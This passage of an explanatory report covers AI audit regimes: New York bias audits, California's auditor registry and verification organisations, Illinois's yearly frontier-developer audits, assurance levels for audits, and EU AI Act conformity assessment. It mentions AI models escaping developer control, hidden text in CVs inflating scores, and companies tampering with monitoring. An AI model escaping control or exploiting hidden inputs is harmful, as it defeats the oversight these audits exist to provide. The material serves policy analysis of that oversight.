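Duflo and colleagues believe every third-party audit market has the same conflict of interest, but they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Nobody seems to have tried a similar experiment with AI auditors.

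New York City's bias audits would be the easiest place to start. The city could collect a fixed fee from employers or vendors, assign the auditors, and have a second auditor recalculate one in five results from the original records. If a recheck cost as much as an audit, rechecking would add 20% to the total bill. The New York State Comptroller repeated the city's own checks and showed why rechecking is useful.

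More open-ended audits would be harder to check. A second pollution sample taken a few days later should give a similar result, but two careful auditors might disagree about which measure of fairness suits the CV-scoring tool. Paying them a bonus for agreeing could encourage both to choose whatever is easiest to measure. Auditors also need time to learn how a complex AI system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when the work takes time to learn, as it might for a financial auditor studying a client's books.

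Random assignment also requires enough good auditors. In Gujarat, more certified firms volunteered than the experiment needed. For AI audits, a regulator might have to choose between waiting a long time for an expert and accepting a quick audit by someone who has never examined a similar system.

The known weaknesses of AI audits also differ from those in Gujarat, where auditors invented readings. The HireVue audit had a narrow scope, and the company exaggerated what the audit covered. Assigning an auditor would not fix the narrow scope if the vendor could still decide what to examine, so the regulator would have to set the scope as well.

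Assigning auditors to vendors would be hard in a voluntary market, because a vendor who dislikes the assigned auditor can decline the audit. An insurer or a large customer could instead choose the auditor and make the audit report a condition of doing business. This would work best if they stood to lose money from a bad system. An employer is less reliable for choosing the auditor in a bias audit, since it may also want a favourable number to publish.

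Even if audits were accurate, bad results would need to have consequences, and New York City's law imposes none. In Gujarat, the most polluting factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could shut off their electricity.

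## California and Illinois: the audit laws of 2026

In 2026 Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to get an independent audit every year. California's two laws set rules for auditors, but neither requires anyone to get an audit.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | Illinois |
| Signed | 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
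| Main effect | Auditors must register and follow rules on independence | The state can designate auditors as experts in AI risk | Large AI developers must get a yearly audit |
| Audits required | None | None | One a year for each covered developer |
| Main deadline | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

### Which audits California regulates

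AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit". The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that exist for an AI system or model and are necessary to comply with state law.

Suppose the CV-scoring vendor has customers in California and hires a firm to check whether its procedures for preventing discrimination comply with the state's employment law. That would probably be a covered audit. An audit that checks only whether the tool follows the vendor's own ethical principles, where those go beyond the law, falls outside the definition. So does a bias audit for New York City, because it concerns another jurisdiction's law. Many ethics audits mix legal and voluntary criteria, so cautious auditors may register even when unsure whether they must.

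California's Government Operations Agency must open an online registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, overstates the rule by describing it as a ban on any AI audit by an unregistered person. A journalist or academic who tests a hiring tool from the outside would not have to register, because they do not examine the vendor's internal controls.

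To register, an auditor gives its business name, contact details, any certifications it holds, and the California laws under which it conducts audits. It also describes its services in up to 500 words and supplies its standard operating procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. In the procedure, the auditor must name any standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information but does not require an exam or a particular qualification.

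Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements for covered audits. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees only the advertisement may take the number as a mark of quality, as website visitors did with the TRUSTe seal.

The agency can charge yearly fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final version cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors registered, the agency would need to charge each of them $50,000 a year to cover its costs. Large accounting firms could easily afford this, but a university spin-off with four employees might not be able to.

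### Rules on independence

A registered auditor cannot audit a company if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also cannot evaluate its own work, such as a bias test it designed for the vendor or a repair it made to an insurer's pricing model. But reasonable payment for an audit does not count as a conflict, so the company being audited can still choose and pay its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reforms there.

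The rules on changing jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature:

| Situation | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor wants to work for the auditee | The auditor could not accept a job there within 12 months of completing the audit | Individuals cannot seek, negotiate or accept a job there while they are taking part in the audit |
| The auditor used to work for the auditee | The auditor could not do the audit if the auditee had employed it in the previous 12 months | The firm cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job there with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit |

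The second change is sensible. A person who sold the vendor's software last year can now audit its data security, but the engineer who built its security controls cannot. The first change is harder to defend. An auditor could sign a favourable report on the CV-scoring vendor and accept a job there days later, as long as they had not discussed the job during the audit. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient even if nobody mentions it. The argument for the final rule is that few people have the skills to audit AI, and a year's ban could discourage some of them from becoming auditors.

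The auditor must give the auditee a signed report with the scope, the results and the evidence for them. Where appropriate, the report must also describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. It must list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report, so a company could still leave the caveats out of its publicity, as HireVue did.

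### Accountants, complaints and removal from the registry

Licensed accountants must register too, but they are exempt from most of the detailed rules. They count as meeting the independence rules if they follow California's accountancy law and the AICPA's professional standards. Their reports can follow the accountants' usual format as long as they cover the required subjects. The exemption avoids giving accountants two sets of similar rules, but it also means two firms doing the same kind of audit can answer to different bodies. If the agency determines that an accountant has broken the rules, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

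For other auditors, the agency can investigate complaints itself. It can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. The agency must first explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own, but an auditor that loses its registration can no longer sell covered audits.

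Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. This could work as badly as New York City's complaints system, since a company with a flattering report has no reason to complain about it and a rejected job applicant is unlikely to see the report. The best source of complaints may be the auditors' own staff. AB 1405 prohibits auditors from retaliating against employees who report violations and from using employment contracts to silence them.

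### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a second status for auditors. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

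- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify suitable metrics and methods
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is independent of the companies it assesses.

An IVO can accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these procedures must cover misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

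Each year, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, along with relevant changes in its governance and funding. The IVO does not have to include the results of any assessment, so legislators may not learn how many companies it refused to approve.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much more ambitious. The April 2025 version would have given companies immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Companies would have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. By July 2026, the bill no longer offered immunity. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) would have set up a seven-member commission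 to write standards for compliance with state law and a more demanding set for safety. IVOs would have judged whether systems substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

The final law drops the commission and the two sets of standards, and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A vendor that passed such an audit could present it in court and still lose to the applicant suing it.

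SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney) calls the framework voluntary. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) uses the phrase "new audit requirements", which is misleading if readers take it to mean that companies must get audits.

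The two laws are mainly preparation. The Assembly committee noted in July that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. The state's existing law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish their safety procedures but not to hire an auditor. Unless another law creates demand for audits, registered auditors will depend on demand from customers, insurers and companies worried about lawsuits.

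### Which developers Illinois covers

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require yearly audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). MeriTalk reports that the bill, SB 315, passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

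It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 116 days to do 10²⁶ operations. Few companies can afford to train a model on this scale. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the Illinois law covers. The CV-scoring vendor would not be covered, even if it built its tool on one of their models.

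### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a covered developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, reduces the risk, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from using its models internally.

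The audit requirement begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The first auditors may therefore have only a short record of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine, although California already requires large developers to publish similar frameworks.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency. This section requires the developer to:

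- follow its own framework and review it at least once a year
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

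The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations and give any recommendations for improvement. It also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The audit requirement does not cover developers' duties under other sections of the Act to report serious incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers.

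### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

Auditors must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published in part. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for material that could help someone steal a model, but they also make it harder for an auditor to keep the evidence behind a finding that the developer disputes.

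The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. Illinois has no register of auditors, so the developer initially decides who qualifies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a high-level summary. The developer can redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and why. The public will therefore see more of these audits than of AB 1405 audits or most of the private audits in earlier sections. However, the developer only has to give the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency the redacted report,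 so they may have to decide whether to investigate without seeing the most important parts.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework risks a penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to change its plans. An Illinois audit can still have consequences that a New York City bias audit lacks, because a finding that the developer ignored its framework is evidence of a violation. A New York employer can publish a terrible impact ratio without breaking the audit law.

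### Catastrophic risk and wider ethics

Illinois defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

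Discrimination is not on this list. If the CV-scoring vendor built its next version on a covered developer's model, and hundreds of employers used the tool to reject 100,000 qualified women, the developer could still get a perfect audit report in Illinois. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in thousands of separate conversations would also fall outside the definition. An ethics audit could examine both harms, as well as whether rejected applicants get an explanation and whether anyone can correct a mistake.

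The Illinois audit also resembles ethics-based auditing in that both can measure a company against commitments it wrote itself. Suppose developer A promises 20 safety tests for each new model and carries out 19, while developer B promises five and carries out all of them. A has a deviation to explain and B has complied, although A did nearly four times as many tests. The Act limits this problem by prescribing the subjects every framework must cover, but it sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum level of risk. If A later cuts its list to five tests, it will probably have to publish the change and its reasons, and critics can compare the old and new frameworks.

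### How thorough an audit can be

Two auditors can answer the same question with very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss |
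|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model's responses to test questions, some internal documents and a few key staff | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
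| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little, even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to delay the release of any model that scores above a set limit. An AAL-1 auditor could spend three weeks giving the model hacking tasks and reading the company's test report. The auditor might find no evidence that the model reliably helps attackers, but would have to trust much of what the company says about its decisions.

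At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read the record of the decision to release the model, and check that the tested model was the one customers use. This could reveal that the company had reported only its best results. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch major training runs as they happen and use records of computing power to look for models the company had not disclosed. At AAL-4, the auditor would also consider whether the company had falsified those records and check the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this level might one day help verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

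They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They say the leading companies should aim for AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment. They said AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain.

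The Illinois Act does not specify a level. An AAL-1 audit would fit the Act poorly, because the auditor must report on controls across the company and AAL-1 focuses on a single system. Brundage and colleagues also concede that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit, while Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The auditor's access to all reasonably necessary materials could support AAL-2. An audit that the developer pays for could not reach AAL-3, which requires outside funding.

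A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. They also want a waiting period before staff move between auditors and companies in either direction, a protection California weakened in AB 1405.

The proposal's many co-authors include academics and people from organisations that test, certify or insure AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. Some of these organisations could gain work from more demanding audits, which is a reason to examine the costs of the higher levels carefully, but the levels are no less useful for describing what an auditor did.

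### Arguments for the laws

The main argument for outside audits is that developers have commercial reasons to judge their own products safe. Publishing more information helps only up to a point, because details about weapons risks or security may need to stay secret. An auditor can examine confidential evidence and tell the public what it supports. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which British and American government institutes found faults in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. These tests are good evidence that outsiders can find what a company's own staff missed, but weaker evidence for private audits, because a government institute does not depend on the developer for future contracts.

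Some of the companies that would be audited support audits. In 2024 Anthropic argued that a testing regime should develop gradually, because it was not obvious what would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory third-party tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He also wanted it to be possible to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

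Illinois does not go that far, because a developer can release a model before, during or after a critical audit. Anthropic's proposal is also stronger on publication, because Anthropic wanted evaluators to publish their own reviews with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information. In Illinois, the developer publishes the auditor's report and initially decides what to remove.

### Objections about standards and auditors

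Technology trade associations opposed California's SB 813, and the Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) opposed an earlier version of the auditor registry. In Illinois, the industry group TechNet resisted the audit requirement, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*.

One serious objection is that nobody has agreed on how to audit catastrophic risk well. CDT points out that there is little agreement on the main risks of AI or how they might arise, and that it is hard to predict how people will use a system. The new laws partly reflect this lack of agreement. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the Illinois law relies on accepted auditing standards without naming any that cover AI.

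The Illinois audit avoids much of the difficulty because an auditor can check whether a developer carried out the tests it promised, and whether the right manager approved the results, without an agreed theory of biological risk. Accountants have checked internal controls this way for decades. But a developer could follow its procedures perfectly and still use a test that fails to detect a dangerous model. Focusing the audit more on adherence to the framework makes it easier to do, but it then shows less about whether the model is safe.

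The other common complaint, made in the Chicago Tribune column on the Illinois law, is that the AI auditing profession does not yet exist. The shortage is real, but Illinois needs auditors for only a small number of companies and has given them until 2028 to prepare. Independent auditors may be harder to find than technically skilled ones, since many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that build them.

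The timing is also awkward, because Illinois audits begin a year before California's registry has to open, and California's criteria for IVOs may not be ready until the day the Illinois requirement starts. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a separate body to oversee them, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. California's registry provides part of this, but it doesn't require anyone to repeat an auditor's work to check that it was right.

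### Whether state rules will diverge

Levi and colleagues see the Illinois Act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that the Act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws on large AI developers. Both law firms have a point, since a company can probably use much the same framework in all three states, but Illinois's yearly audit has no counterpart in the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

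The differences could soon matter more to auditors than to developers. If a developer asked one firm to check its compliance with both the Illinois and California laws in a single audit in 2029, the firm would have to register in California and follow both states' rules on independence. New York could add a third set. A bill on third-party verification of large AI developers, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), went to committee in July.

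Both states have tried to limit duplication. SB 813 directs the California agency to accept existing audits where practicable, if they meet the same requirements. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law or standard instead of its Act, if that law or standard is at least substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. It has no similar arrangement for audits under another state's law. Illinois also prevents its cities from regulating frontier models, so Chicago cannot add a local audit requirement for them.

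### Virginia and the federal government

Virginia considered licensing IVOs before California finished its own law. As introduced, HB 797 would have let organisations apply to a state agency for a licence, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders a study of whether such a scheme is feasible. The study was due by 1 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the commission met the deadline. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), still a discussion draft in June, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. In September, AI companies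 made their voluntary agreement with the White House on outside assessors. Governor Newsom of California was still calling for national rules when he signed the state's two laws that month.

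## The EU AI Act's conformity assessment, step by step

Illinois makes a few large developers hire an outside auditor. The EU AI Act covers far more companies but lets most of them check their own systems. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells it or puts it to use. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, is responsible for the assessment. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally. In the CV-scoring example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

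Most of the procedure comes from the original Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). In July 2026 the EU changed parts of it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

A provider goes through these steps:

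1. Decide whether the system is high-risk.
2. Make it meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
3. Set up a quality management system and write the technical documentation.
4. Assess the system, or have an outside body assess it.
5. Sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking.
6. Register the system, if it is for one of the Act's listed uses.
7. Monitor it after release, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

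### When the rules start to apply

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date in Article 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the EU, the delay was mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that have to supervise the system were late. Germany's network regulator, for example, became the Act's market surveillance authority and complaints office only on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

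The part of the Act that contains the assessment procedure has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But no provider has to complete an assessment yet, because the rules on which systems are high-risk and the provider's duty to have them assessed do not apply until the later dates.

Some systems will avoid the assessment for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. If the CV-scoring vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without an assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

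### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so it covers the CV-scoring tool.

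A provider can argue that a system on the list is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files by date. The provider must still write down its reasons and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as tools that score CVs. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's performance at work.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that requires a third-party conformity assessment under a European law listed in Annex I. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also no longer meets the assessment condition if it needs third-party assessment only because of, for example, radio interference.

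The amendments also moved machinery to a separate list. AI in machines will mostly fall under the EU's machinery law. The European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The requirements in Articles 8 to 15

Article 8 requires a high-risk system to meet the other seven articles, taking into account its intended purpose and the current state of the technology. The right-hand column shows how those articles apply to the CV-scoring tool.

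| Article | Requirement | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Test whether career breaks lower women's scores, and set the acceptable gap before testing |
| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check whose past CVs trained the model and who is missing |
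| 11: technical documentation | Write down how the system works and how it complies | Describe the model, data and test results |
| 12: records | Make the system log events automatically | Log each score with the software version |
| 13: information for deployers | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Warn employers about groups for which the scores are less accurate |
| 14: human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let recruiters interview someone with a low score |
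| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist errors and attacks | Check that hidden text in a CV cannot raise its score |

These requirements are closer to an ethics audit than Illinois's rules on catastrophic risk are, because they cover discrimination and human control. But they set no minimum impact ratio or maximum error rate. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds it sets in advance. In the first worked example, the tool had an impact ratio of 0.69 but equal error rates for women and men. The vendor could choose equal error rates as its measure and comply with the Act, if it could defend that choice. It would also have to comply with discrimination law, which might require something else.

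Measuring bias often requires sensitive data. European data-protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and some other subjects, so a vendor might be unable to check whether its tool disadvantages disabled applicants. A new Article 4a, which replaces and extends an earlier provision, lets providers use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must then protect the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Vendors may still lack the data they need, because applicants may prefer not to state their ethnicity.

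### The quality management system and the documentation

Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. The quality management system must include written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring, incident reports and record-keeping, and assign responsibility to particular managers and staff. Smaller companies can organise this more simply, but they must still provide the same level of protection.

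The technical documentation covers one system. Annex IV requires it to describe the system's intended purpose, design, data origins, human oversight measures, tests and their results, and the plan for monitoring after release. For the CV-scoring tool, the file should show which CVs were used to train version 3, who labelled them, and the results of the last bias test. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market.

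Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones that the amendments call small mid-caps, may use a simplified form for the documentation. Outside assessors must accept this form.

### Three routes, only some with an outside assessor

People often claim that every high-risk AI system needs an independent audit, but this is wrong. Article 43 provides three routes:

| System | Route | Does an outsider assess it? |
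|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems in the seven areas other than biometrics | Internal control, under Annex VI | No |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A choice between internal control and a notified body if the provider has fully applied suitable standards; otherwise a notified body, under Annex VII | Sometimes |
| AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | It depends on the product's law |

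A notified body is a public or private assessor that an EU country has designated to assess conformity. Providers in the seven other areas can hire an auditor, but the procedure does not require one. These providers include those whose systems help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. The Commission can later bring some of these uses under Annex VII.

High-risk AI does not always need an outside check. Some product laws, such as European toy law, let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow approved standards, and the amended Act confirms that they keep this option when they add high-risk AI. The misunderstanding may come partly from the word "high-risk", which suggests an outside check. The rule for products adds to the confusion, because an AI component is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment.

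### The CV-scoring tool under internal control

Suppose the vendor finishes a new version in January 2028. Annex VI requires it to make three checks. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements in the table above. Finally, it confirms that its development process and monitoring plan for the tool match the documentation.

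Suppose the tool is the version from the ISO/IEC 42001 example, which invites 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women, but the vendor has now limited the gap to five percentage points. The gap is ten points, so the vendor cannot honestly conclude that the tool passed. It might find that the model penalises career breaks, remove that feature and retrain the model. If the next test finds 79% and 76%, the tool is within the limit, and the vendor records both results and the change it made.

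The first version would have passed under the 15-point limit from the earlier example. Nobody outside the company has to approve the limit before the tool goes on sale, although an authority could challenge it later.

The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance, and keeps it for ten years. It also adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the Act's definition of the CE marking as one a provider uses to indicate that its system conforms. The letters "CE" on the CV-scoring tool would therefore be the vendor's own statement, and would not mean that the EU or an independent laboratory had tested it. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number follows the letters.

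Before selling the tool, the vendor registers itself and the tool in an EU database. Most of the entries will be public. They include the intended purpose, a basic description of the data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant may learn more from the tool's entry than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the instructions must describe the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The full technical documentation stays with the vendor unless an authority asks for it.

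The employer does not repeat the assessment, but it has to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

### A biometric system under a notified body

Suppose another company sells face-recognition cameras for football stadium entrances, so that staff can stop supporters banned from matches. This is remote biometric identification, one of the uses listed in Annex III. Other laws, especially on data protection, may prohibit a particular stadium from using it.

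Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) states that the company can choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. The Commission can adopt common specifications as a substitute. If the necessary standards do not exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Most of the standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so a biometric provider that wanted an assessment now would have to use a notified body.

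The company applies to one notified body. The body audits the quality management system, then examines the technical documentation. It must have full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its work. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run its own. It can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters only when every other reasonable way of verifying compliance has failed.

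In a test with 20,000 visitors, suppose the company reports that the system wrongly flags 0.3% of them, which is 60 people. The notified body asks for the results by group:

| Group | Visitors | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Group B | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Total | 20,000 | 60 | 0.3% |

Visitors in group B are five times as likely to be wrongly stopped. Averaging hid this difference, as pooling the figures did in New York. The body can demand an explanation and more tests. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

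If 20 banned supporters come to the match and the system recognises 18 of them, staff will receive 78 alerts, of which only 18 (23%) will be correct. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The assessor should check that the system makes this review practical when a queue is waiting.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years and can be renewed after a new assessment. The company then signs its declaration, adds the CE marking with the body's number, and registers the system. The notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may retest the system. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

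Private companies normally choose and pay their notified body. Providers of biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities cannot choose when they need an outside assessment, because the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* explains. The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office usually responsible for the assessment when the same corporate group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the biometric system built on it. The Commission hands the work to a notified body, but the provider still pays that body directly.

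### Regulated products and the new Article 43(3)

For a medical device, the manufacturer follows the procedure in medical-device law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, would typically already need assessment by a notified body under that law. That assessment would also cover requirements such as those on training data and human oversight, so the manufacturer would not need a separate procedure.

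The 2026 version of Article 43(3) requires the assessment to include the provider's quality management system, which the earlier version did not list. It also clarifies that the product's procedure applies when a system is both part of a regulated product and on the Annex III list.

Under the original Act, manufacturers that may assess their own products by following harmonised standards keep this option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The amendments leave this condition in place. A toy company could follow every toy standard and still lose the option if no suitable AI standard or common specification existed.

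Under both the original Act and the amendments, notified bodies that assess such products under the product laws may also examine the AI in them. An authority must already have checked that these bodies are independent of the companies they assess, do not design or advise on the systems, and have enough competent staff. The amendments add a deadline of 28 January 2028 for these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act.

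The article sets a deadline for applications, but under an introductory recital the power itself lasts only 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the recital were right, existing bodies would lose the power about six months before the product rules begin on 2 August 2028. The article should prevail, because recitals help interpret EU law but cannot override it. Even so, a body still waiting for a decision in 2028 would want written confirmation from its national authority.

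### Who can be a notified body, and how many there are

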